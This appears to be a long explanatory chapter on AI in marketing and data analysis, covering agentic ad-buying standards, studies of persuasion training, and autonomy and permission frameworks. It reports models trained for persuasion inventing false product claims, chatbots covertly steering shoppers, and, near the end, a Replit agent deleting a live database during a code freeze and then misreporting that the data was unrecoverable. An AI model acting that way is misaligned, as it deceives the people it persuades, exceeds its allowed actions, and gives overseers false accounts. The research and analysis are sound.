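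Agents and sellers need a common format for such requests. In October 2025, a group of companies including Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic launched the Ad Context Protocol, an open-source interface that agents can use to find advertising space and start campaigns. IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, published a competing plan in January 2026 and named it Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP) the following month. According to Rijo, IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer later counted thirteen functions that both projects cover.

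Early use was modest. In March 2026, IAB Tech Lab's register of agents had ten entries, all of them servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic that connects language models to outside tools and data. None was an agent that deals directly with other agents. Some of these connections are also deliberately limited. Microsoft's server lets an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude read an advertising account and diagnose a budget problem, but not change anything.

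Buying agents can make a kind of error that auction-time bidding does not. The lamp shop's software calculates its bid with a formula, so someone can trace a wrong bid to the wrong prediction that produced it. A language model can make up a plausible price. If an agent has no market data and offers $12 per thousand views for space that usually sells for $8, an order for five million views costs $20,000 too much.

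On 30 July 2026, IAB Tech Lab released version 2.3 of AAMP, which added an approval gate for vendors and a field for the origin of each price. The field is meant to stop agents from inventing bids when they lack real market data. It should help if the seller's system rejects any price without a source. But an agent that can invent a price can also invent its source, so someone still has to check the entry against real records.

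Shoppers are getting agents too. Expansión reports that Meta's Muse can already compare prices among connected shops in Mexico and buy cinema tickets. If an agent chooses a product, an ad the shopper saw earlier may matter less than the price and description in the shop's catalogue. A bidding model trained on how people browse would then have to learn from quite different behaviour.

### The dispute over the word "agentic"

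Several people in the industry object that most "agentic" advertising is not agentic. In Digiday's *Agentic advertising is closer than you think and further than you hope*, Jamie Allen, who works on advertising technology at the chip company Nvidia, says the industry confuses genuine agency with a well-structured automated workflow that people manage by chatting with it. James Chandler, chief strategy officer of the trade body IAB UK, agrees that much of what people call agentic is still sophisticated automation.

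There are good reasons to believe them. Vendors have long exaggerated how independent their products are. Around a decade ago, according to Rijo, a company called Adgorithms was already marketing its software, Albert, as the first fully autonomous AI marketing platform. Neither of the new standards was widely adopted when Digiday wrote, and the advertising group Omnicom described its live campaigns through agents as small and early. But Allen himself thought that trading between agents could reach a large scale within six to twelve months if the standards kept up.

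The objection matters most for testing. Developers can check every step of a fixed workflow, but not every order a buying agent might compose. So a firm that buys an "agent" but receives a workflow probably has a system that is easier to control.

However, a workflow can also spend money without approval. Auction-time bidding is clearly automation, and it makes more unsupervised decisions in an hour than an experimental buying agent is likely to make in a year. Someone who reserves the word "agentic" for systems that plan their own steps can reasonably not apply it to the bidding software or most of the new products. But the label doesn't tell us whether a person checks a system's decisions, and the bidding software is already an agent by the definition used here.

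The main barrier to more autonomy may be permission. Wes ter Haar, chief AI officer of the marketing company Monks, told Digiday about a client that asked whether AI could run its marketing from end to end. He answered that it could, but that the client's marketing team was not ready to allow it.

Digiday gives another reason for caution, which applies to simple automation as much as to agents. Marketing aims to change what people do, so a system that acts on its predictions also changes the conditions it learned from. If the lamp shop's ads reach everyone who was about to buy a lamp, next month's visitors will be less interested, and last month's figure of 2% will be too high.

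### The four questions

Auction-time bidding is almost as narrow as the churn model. It predicts clicks and purchases, sets prices and chooses between ads, but it cannot answer a customer's question. The newer buying agents are broader because they have to interpret a written request and choose among sellers.

Both kinds can act. The bidding software does so in every auction, while many marketing assistants still only draft or recommend.

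The advertiser checks the goals beforehand and the results afterwards, but nobody checks what the system does in between. The check on results depends on the platform's reports, which may leave out searches that got no clicks or count a sale twice. The platform can see far more, but it earns money from the advertising it would be checking. Outside researchers can buy test ads and compare who sees them, but this is slow, and the system changes every few months.

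Most financial losses are limited because a campaign stops when its budget runs out. A firm that checks its sales against its bank records can also catch a bad target or a double-counted sale within days. Skewed delivery has no such limit, because a campaign can meet every target while leaving people out. Those people rarely find out, like customers who miss out on a retention offer. By the time anyone notices the pattern in a job ad, the employer has usually filled the post.

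## Language models trained to sell

Bidding software spends a firm's money without human approval, so it fairly obviously needs watching. A language model that writes product descriptions looks much safer because it only produces text, an employee decides whether to publish it, and a shopper decides whether to buy. Someone who judges risk by whether a system acts alone would probably consider this one very low-risk.

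A sales pitch is meant to change what its reader does, and a firm can train a model to do this better. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether such training also makes a model less truthful. The title refers to blogger Scott Alexander's essay about competition that pushes everyone to give up something they value.

### Training on simulated shoppers

El and Zou used two small language models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the sales task, they took descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. The training had three steps:

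1. The model read a product description and wrote two one-paragraph pitches for it. Its instructions were to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the description.
2. A different model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, played 20 shoppers with different biographies. Each shopper read both pitches, commented on them and chose one.
3. The researchers kept the pitch that most shoppers chose, discarded the other, and trained the model to write more like the winner.

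This method is called *rejection fine-tuning*. The second method, *text feedback*, also trained the model to predict the shoppers' comments. A shopper might say they liked knowing what a watch case was made of, which gives the model more information than the shopper's choice alone. Neither method involved asking the model for false claims.

El and Zou ran the same procedure in two other settings. In one, the models wrote campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and simulated voters chose between them. In the other, they wrote social media posts about news articles, and simulated users picked the post they would "like".

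To detect deception in the sales pitches, the researchers asked GPT-4o, in wording close to that of US consumer protection law, whether each pitch involved conduct likely to be unfair or deceptive. They counted a campaign statement or post as disinformation if it contained any figure missing from the source. They also used GPT-4o to check the statements for populist language and the posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

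Before training, the model's pitch for one product, a Garmin watch case, did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described a "soft and flexible silicone material", although the Amazon description did not mention silicone.

### The gains and the false claims

El and Zou summarise their results in three comparisons:

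- **Sales:** a 6.3% gain came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- **Elections:** a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- **Social media:** a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains in audience preference and the increases in deception are on different scales. The researchers measured a gain by counting how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's. A tie would be 50%, so a gain of 6.3% means the trained model won 56.3% of the comparisons. The shoppers had to choose one of the two, so the experiment did not measure whether better pitches led to more purchases overall. The increases in deception are relative to the starting rate, which was often very low.

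The first two comparisons also combine results from different models or training methods. In sales, the 6.3% gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% increase from text feedback. In elections, the gain in votes came from Llama and the increases came from Qwen. The table below shows only results from text feedback and pairs each model's gain with the change in its own output.

| Setting and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts flagged as deceptive or as disinformation |
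|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% before, 2.60% after |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% before, 1.27% after |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% before, 6.41% after |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% before, 7.23% after |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% before, 5.53% after |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% before, 4.79% after |

The evidence that training made Llama's sales pitches more deceptive is quite weak. The share flagged as deceptive rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and the whole increase came from one round, with no change in the other two. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive after training but did not win noticeably more shoppers.

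The social media result for Qwen is much stronger. Out of 1,024 posts, the number with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to 49, and all three rounds of judging agreed closely. But Llama's posts contained fewer such figures after training, even though they also received more "likes".

El and Zou then repeated the experiment with shoppers, voters and users described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive sales pitches again became more common, and the evidence was stronger this time. With text feedback, Llama's rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and the rate in every round after training was higher than in any round before it. Populist language again increased. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The experiment supports the claim that training for sales can increase deception,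 but not that it always does or that the increase is large.

### Why a reward for persuasion can reward falsehood

The simulated shoppers saw the two pitches but not the original product description. A shopper who wanted a soft watch case would therefore vote for a pitch that described the case as silicone, whether or not that was true. A pitch that isn't limited to the facts in the description can add any detail that shoppers might like. The prompt included an instruction to stay true to the description, but the votes alone determined which pitches the model learned from.

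A simple calculation shows how this can build up. Let p be the share of pitches that contain an invented detail, and let w be the chance that such a pitch beats one without it. If the model learns to copy the winners exactly, the share after one round of training is

new share = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

Suppose that 5% of pitches contain a made-up claim and that these pitches beat truthful ones 60% of the time. After one round of training, the share of pitches with made-up claims is 0.05 + (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.2), or about 6%. After ten rounds, it is about 25%. El and Zou trained each model for only one round, which may help explain why most of their increases were small.

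If shoppers can spot invented claims well enough to push w below 50%, the same formula makes false claims rarer with every round. El and Zou acknowledge that real buyers might do this, because they know things about the world and can penalise a claim that seems wrong. The simulated shoppers also never received a product, whereas a real buyer who receives a plastic case can return it and leave a bad review.

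### Later tests of the same mechanism

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism in a setting where invented facts are easier to identify. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and stated the probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability.

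After 100 training steps, the prosecutor was far more persuasive. With a juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller of the two main models raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. It also went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six. Invented claims were less common with a juror who started at 50%, which suggests that a sceptical audience can make the problem worse if it can't check the facts.

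The tendency to invent claims also carried over to other tasks. When Wei and colleagues had the same models play a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, the models invented substantially more claims than before the courtroom training. So a firm that trains a model to sell one product may find it less truthful about others.

These models did not always identify their invented claims as false. When the researchers showed them invented claims and asked whether each was a true fact about the case, the models made more mistakes as training went on, and more when asked in the middle of the argument than when asked separately. Training them to spot invented claims brought their accuracy close to 100% but barely changed how often they used dishonest or coercive tactics.

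Penalising dishonest or coercive tactics worked better. One version of the training subtracted 0.3 points from the model's score for each type of tactic it used. A prosecutor who used two such tactics to raise the probability of conviction from 10% to 90% would score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, while an honest prosecutor who raised it only to 50% would score 0.4. Use of these tactics fell by more than half, although the models' persuasiveness improved much less than it had without the penalty. Coercion fell more than distortion of the facts. An automated judge both set the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the improvement may come from tactics that the judge failed to recognise.

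Evidence from negotiation is mixed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that models trained to get the best deal became deceptive without any special reward for deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that 50 steps of training for business results raised the rate of deception by two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. That training was half as long as the courtroom training, so the two results may not conflict.

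### How far the simulations apply to real firms

The automated judging has limits beyond the instability in the sales results. El and Zou compared it with human judgments of 20 sales pitches and found agreement on 18. This is reassuring, but 20 pitches are too few to establish the error rate of a test meant to detect changes of less than one percentage point. The disinformation test is also crude, because it would flag a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere and miss a false statement that contained no number.

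Both models were also small, even for 2025. A larger model might write a persuasive pitch from the true facts alone, or it might invent details that are harder to catch. El and Zou's results can't show which is more likely.

In an online survey, 38 people compared pitches for 49 products. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), which is very close to the result with simulated shoppers. But the significance test treated every choice as independent, although the same 38 people made all of them. Participants also only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and did not spend any money. The survey did not test whether false claims were the reason for their preference.

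Some safeguards already exist. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models to write campaign statements, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it concerned elections. It accepted the sales and social media jobs.

### Persuading real people

Two papers from 2026 report experiments on how much a language model can influence real people. Both teams gave instructions to existing models, as any firm could, rather than training a model to persuade.

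In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people in the United States to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored in their own records, so about 20% of people would have picked one by chance. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, and others talked to a chatbot.

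| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Comparing the second and third rows shows that the persuasion mattered far more than the chat format. The labels had no statistically significant effect, and only 22% of people in the third group noticed any bias.

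In these conversations, the chatbots praised the sponsored books, tailored the praise to the reader, and added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. The caveats and flat descriptions had the strongest association with people choosing a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary these tactics separately. The chatbots rarely invented claims outright, so an employee who checked each sentence for accuracy would have found little to correct.

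Participants could also exchange their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so than the others. They seem to have wanted their books as much as the other participants wanted theirs. The harm here is therefore modest, but the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, and a shop that promoted its most overpriced products could do more harm.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion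 on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| Debaters from the same group after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

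The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could see what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relationship to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. This supports the explanation for El and Zou's results, because a reader who can't tell true claims from false ones will reward both.

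In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, or a professional fundraiser. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had collected over £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

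The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants got a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The fading matters less for a shop, which only needs the effect to last until the customer pays. But the participants were volunteers paid to spend several minutes texting with a stranger, and most shoppers would not give a chatbot that much attention.

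### The four questions

All these experiments use general-purpose models, and the same model could write a sales pitch, a campaign statement or an appeal for charity. Training a model for one purpose can have effects beyond that purpose, as the invented claims about houses show.

None of the models could place an order or spend money. A chatbot that leaves the purchase to the shopper is a tool by the definition used here. A tool's user usually makes the final decision, like the marketer with a list of customers likely to leave, but in these cases the person the firm wants to influence makes it.

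An employee can compare a written pitch with the product's specifications before publishing it, which would catch the silicone watch case. This takes a lot of staff time for a shop with thousands of products and is impossible in a live conversation unless the shopper waits for each reply. Shoppers can check some claims themselves, but the evidence suggests they often won't notice a false claim or a biased recommendation.

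The risks of software acting alone and of software influencing people call for different safeguards. If software doubles its bids by mistake, the firm loses money but nobody is persuaded of anything, and requiring approval could prevent the loss. Approval by the firm is much less useful against influence that benefits the firm. A manager who wants to sell sponsored books has little reason to stop a chatbot that sells them well. Protection then depends on outsiders, such as a consumer regulator, or on laws that restrict manipulation. The two risks combine when a chatbot talks to thousands of customers at once and nobody reads the conversations.

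Most commercial harm of this kind is reversible. For example, a customer can return a watch case that was falsely sold as silicone. But a customer who bought a worse product because the chatbot undersold a better one has no obvious reason to complain. An election is harder still to correct, because a voter who later learns that a campaign's figures were false cannot vote again until the next election.

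## Language models that analyse data, and how much they are allowed to do

A firm can also use a general-purpose model on its own records. A manager types a question and the model looks up the answer in the company's databases, so the manager doesn't have to wait for an analyst. Researchers call such a system a *data agent*. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* that Uber's data agent handles over 1.2 million queries a month, and that thousands of OpenAI's employees use one that covers 70,000 datasets.

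A firm that uses AI to analyse data may let the model do more than write a report for somebody to read. Data analysis sounds like the safest use of AI in business because it seems to end with that report.

### From a question to a report

Suppose the manager of the lamp shop asks why sales fell in the North in the second quarter. The database is far too large for the model to read in full, so the model works in a loop:

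1. It lists the tables and their columns. The orders table holds a date, an amount and a customer number, but no region. The customers table holds a customer number and a region.
2. It writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. The query matches each order to a customer by number, keeps the customers in the North and adds up the amounts for each quarter.
3. The database runs the query and returns an error, because the query used the column name "region" and the table uses "area".
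4. The model corrects the name and tries again. This time the result is $500,000 for the first quarter and $380,000 for the second.
5. It writes further queries to look for a cause, such as sales by product or by week, and then reports to the manager.

Real questions can take many more rounds. The three agents that Ma and colleagues tested averaged 16 to 31 language model calls per question, and one needed 160 calls for its hardest question.

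The error in step 3 did no harm because the database rejected the query and the model could correct it. But the result in step 4 is wrong, and nothing flagged it. In April the shop introduced a new checkout in the North, which writes customer numbers as "C-1042" instead of "1042", so the query could not match those orders to any customer and left them out.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
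|---|---|---|---|
| All northern orders | 10,000 orders, $500,000 | 9,200 orders, $460,000 | −8% |
| Orders the query matched | 10,000 orders, $500,000 | 7,600 orders, $380,000 | −24% |

While looking for a cause, the model finds that a discount in the North ended on 1 April. It reports that ending the discount cost the shop almost a quarter of its northern sales. The report contains a figure, a date and a sensible reason, so the manager may well bring the discount back.

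The model would catch the missing orders if it added up the sales it found in every region and compared the sum with the total in the orders table. The two figures differ by $80,000.

Correcting the figure doesn't explain why sales fell by 8%. The discount ended that quarter, but a rival may also have opened nearby. If the shop ended the same discount in the South on the same day and sales there held steady, the end of the discount is a less likely explanation. As with retention offers, the best evidence would come from an experiment in which a random group of customers kept the discount. Ma and colleagues left questions like "why are my sales going down?" out of their benchmark because they have no single stable answer. Their scores therefore cover questions with definite answers, which are easier to check than an answer to the manager's question.

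### How often data agents get it right

Older tests mostly asked a model to write one SQL query for one database, and models now do very well on some of them. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow has risen from 23.8% to 96.7%. But it also cites an audit that found errors in 62.8% of the test's published reference queries, so a high score partly measures agreement with faulty answers.

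Ma and colleagues built a harder test after interviewing six companies that were developing data agents. The test has 104 questions about 17 datasets, and every question requires data from at least two databases. The researchers also made the data messy on purpose. For example, the same book might be "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another.

The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answered 57% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52% and 48%. With five attempts, the best agent got at least one right answer for 70% of questions, though this helps a manager little if they can't tell which attempt is right. The marking was also lenient, since it accepted any response that contained the correct answer, even if the response included incorrect statements.

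Most wrong answers came from a bad plan or a faulty program, and only about one in ten came from choosing the wrong data. These shares are rough, because an AI judge sorted the failures and fully agreed with a human reviewer on only 20 of 30. In one faulty program, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and recorded the wrong gender. One bad plan was to average the books' average ratings instead of the individual reviews. If one book has a single five-star review and another has 99 reviews averaging three stars, averaging the averages gives 4 and averaging the reviews gives 3.02, and both calculations run without an error.

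Agents did not always look for such problems. The researchers corrupted the award numbers in a dataset of US government contracts and normally warned the agents. Without the warning, the agents did less checking, never discovered the corruption and gave wrong answers. *AvalancheBench* (2026), which sets 58 business questions within longer briefs, similarly found that agents failed mainly in constructing the analysis.

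The newest test, published in October 2026, also covers what agents do with their findings. Tomitsuka and colleagues, who work for the data-agent vendor TextQL, simulated a New York food delivery company with 81 million orders. They stored its records in 235 tables and hid the simulator's own data from the agents, such as which accounts were fraudulent. The agents had 210 tasks, including forecasting costs, banning fraudulent accounts and dividing up bonus budgets. The researchers scored many of the agents' decisions by their consequences in the simulation. For example, an agent gained credit for the fraud its bans prevented and lost credit for the honest customers they shut out.

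Fourteen models took the test. The table shows the four with the highest average scores. A task counted as solved if the model scored at least 95 out of 100 on it.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average score | Finance | Fraud | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | 59.5 | 90.0 | 66.1 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6% | 51.8 | 75.6 | 62.5 | 34.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 51.8 | 85.8 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
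| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | 49.5 | 87.1 | 47.6 | 38.4 |

Many of the failed attempts used sound statistics for the wrong purpose. In one group of tasks, models had to decide where to cut $9.6 million from a company's yearly budget for courier bonuses, which it pays to avoid higher "surge" pay at busy times. GPT-6 Astra cut the bonuses where they bought the fewest hours of work, and its plan lost $86,281. An equal cut everywhere would have saved about $400,000. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out how bonuses affected surge pay and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. The average score across models rose from 18.5 to 61.7 when the prompt included the purpose of the bonuses and the fact that the data had a comparison group.

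In another task, agents had to work out how many location reports the couriers' app had sent. The app sends one every half hour while a courier is idle, but the database keeps only the hourly ones. Of 47 completed attempts, 46 got every monthly figure wrong. In one of these, GPT-6 Astra noted that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. Agents were also overconfident in their forecasts. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so only 44.8% of the time.

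Tomitsuka and colleagues acknowledge that these scores do not estimate how a data agent would perform at a real company. Each model attempted each task once at each setting, in a single simulated world. The simulated records were tidier than most real ones, which probably made the tasks easier. But the benchmark withheld written definitions of terms such as "active member", which a real firm can give its agent.

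There is some evidence that such preparation helps. *AgentOnto* (2026) describes a system that first builds an *ontology*, a structured description of what the data means and how its parts relate. The system handled an average of 87.5% of requests correctly across two subject areas, compared with 55.0% for the best of the other methods. But those methods used different procedures throughout, so the ontology alone may not account for the difference.

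### The same model as tool and agent

The lamp shop can turn its model from a tool into an agent without changing the model at all. It only has to change the permissions:

- **No access:** The model writes a query, and an analyst runs it. The analyst may notice that the number of orders looks too low.
- **Permission to read:** The model runs its own queries and sends the manager a report. It acts on its own within the analysis, but it is still a tool for the decision about the discount.
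- **Permission to change records:** The model can also "correct" customer numbers. If it does this badly, every later report that uses the table will be wrong.
- **Permission to change the online shop:** The model brings back the discount itself. At $5 off each of 9,200 orders, this costs the shop $46,000 a quarter.

The model's explanation for the fall in sales is equally wrong in all four cases, but the cases differ in how far the mistake gets before anyone can stop it.

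Feng and colleagues make a similar argument using the example of a user who asks an agent how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents. Its model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels of autonomy, and only the user's role changes.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
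|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports | Edits the plan, analyses the data and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks which topics to explore | Comments and requests changes, but cannot take over directly |
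| 4. Approver | Chooses the datasets and methods, and stops only when it is stuck or needs approval | Supplies passwords and approves important actions |
| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report | Can read a log of what the agent did and switch it off |

Users are less likely to notice an error at each higher level. A collaborator who analyses the data might see that some records are missing. An approver probably would not, because the agent would ask for a database password but would have no reason to ask about the format of customer numbers. Feng and colleagues say it may be hard for an agent to tell reliably which actions are important enough to need approval. They also warn that users may lose interest and approve whatever the agent proposes. With such a user, a level 4 agent is little safer than a level 5 agent.

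More user involvement can make the results worse if the material is too complex for the user, who may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Level 5 may also be reasonable in a test environment where the agent's actions cannot affect anything outside it.

The levels describe how much the user takes part in the work, not how much damage the work can do. In this example, even the level 5 agent only writes a report. A level 4 agent that can change prices has less autonomy but could cost a shop far more money. Feng and colleagues partly address this by proposing *autonomy certificates*, in which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. If the developer added a tool that could alter a database, the agent would need a new certificate.

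### ExxonMobil's separate scales

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a way for a company to decide how much an AI system is allowed to do. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil, which reviews the risks of its AI projects before approving them. They compare an AI system to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval. Their framework therefore grades each system separately for capability (C1 to C5) and permission (A1 to A5).

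| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permission: what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when someone calls it | Carry out one limited task when someone calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people do everything else |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a set task, such as "analyze this dataset" | Carry out a series of steps under supervision |
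| 4 | Plan open-ended work from a goal, such as "build a market analysis report" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Make decisions under policies that people set in advance |

At A3, every action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or some other protection against harm. The authors expect most real systems to stay between A1 and A3.

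Reviewers grade capability first, which sets a ceiling on permission. A system graded C3 can have permission level A3 at most. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower permission level. If it is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

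Forecasting shows how the capability scale works. A time-series model, which predicts future values from past ones, is only C1 if it works alone. One simple version moves the previous forecast part of the way toward what actually happened:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual sales − old forecast)

Suppose the lamp shop had forecast northern sales of $500,000, actual sales were $460,000, and α is 0.5. The model's new forecast is $480,000. A system is C2 if it calls such a model, analyses the mood of the market and takes the firm's internal knowledge into account. It might raise the forecast to $495,000 because a rival is closing its northern shop.

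The C2 system can use information that the formula leaves out, but it can also give too much weight to a rumour, so a higher grade doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Either system can produce its forecast without being allowed to act on it. An agent that ordered stock based on the forecast would need at least A3, which requires at least C3.

ExxonMobil's data-engineering agent can do more than the company allows it to do. It finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that includes live readings from drilling sensors. When an employee asks for a repair, a supervising agent passes the job to specialised agents. One locates the missing data, another reads the logs to find out why it is missing, and another starts a *backfill*, a job that fills the gap.

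Each specialised agent is only C3, but the combined system is C4 because it can break a goal into tasks and coordinate them. Reviewers who graded only the agents would have set the ceiling too low. The company allows the system only A3, so a person watches the results and approves important repairs. An unsupervised backfill could corrupt other data that depends on the platform, or waste a lot of computing power. The company could also lower the permission to A2 without regrading the system's capability, and the system would then only recommend repairs.

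The case for A3 relies partly on the claim that the repairs are reversible, but a bad repair can be reversed only if someone notices it. Zheng and colleagues themselves list silent faults in the data as one of the risks, and a supervisor who sees a filled gap may assume that the job succeeded.

ExxonMobil is stricter with a system that helps engineers search about 20,000 field reports a year and choose equipment for oil and gas wells. The system is C3 but may only give advice (A2). Nobody can undo a wrong choice once the equipment is down a well, and engineers often need their own judgment to recognise a wrong answer. The paper explains how ExxonMobil sets permissions, but it doesn't give error rates for either system or say how often supervisors catch mistakes.

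The framework doesn't fit the advertising software described earlier very well. Bidding software predicts and calculates but does not plan, so it would probably be graded C1 or C2, which allows A2 at most. In practice it spends money all day within limits the advertiser set in advance, which is closest to A4. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their table of maximum permissions doesn't include this exception. A company that applied the table strictly would have to ban most automated advertising or grade the software as more capable than it is.

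### A third set of levels

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, combine capability and permission in a single scale, modelled on the standard levels for self-driving cars:

- **L0:** People do all the work.
- **L1:** The system answers a request, for example by writing a query, and a person runs and checks it.
- **L2:** The system connects to the database, runs its own code and corrects mistakes, but follows a sequence of steps that people designed.
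- **L3:** The system designs the sequence itself, under supervision, for many kinds of data work.
- **L4:** The system looks for problems and deals with them without instructions or supervision.
- **L5:** The system invents new methods, and people are no longer needed.

Their example of an L3 request is "analyze customer churn". The system would have to find the records, clean them, choose a method and run the analysis. The choice of method could easily decide whether the result is useful, since a model that predicts who will leave and one that predicts who will respond to an offer can pick very different customers. An analyst has already made that choice at L2, whereas at L3 the system makes it and the supervisor has to notice if it is a bad one.

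The survey concluded that no system had fully reached L3. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, still called the most advanced systems "Proto-L3". But Feng and colleagues had already placed several products at their own level 3 in June 2025. The frameworks don't contradict each other, because they define level 3 differently.

| Framework | What level 3 requires | Examples |
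|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The agent plans and does most of the work, and consults the user | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | The company lets the system act under supervision | The data-engineering agent |
| Zhu and colleagues | The system designs and runs many kinds of data work under supervision | None fully |

Zhu and colleagues require a system to be versatile as well as independent, so a product that plans its own web research but can't repair a database falls short of L3. Their scale is useful for judging a vendor's claim to sell an "AI data scientist". Luo and colleagues complain that vendors call systems with very different levels of autonomy "data agents". The scale is less useful for deciding what a system should be allowed to do, because a script that deletes old records every night needs limits even though it has almost none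 of the abilities the higher levels require.

### When the only limit is an instruction

All these frameworks assume that a system stays within the limits people set. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company whose software writes and runs programs for its users, exceeded its limits by deleting the database that Jason Lemkin's live application used. Lemkin, of the software-business community SaaStr, had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

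Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, so the evidence for it doesn't rest on Lemkin's account alone. The agent's statements are much less reliable. It wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce that word without being in any such state, and the word doesn't explain why the agent ran the command. According to Fortune (2025), it also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then recovered it. Masad said that Replit had backups all along, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Anyone investigating such an incident therefore needs the database's own logs as well as the agent's explanation.

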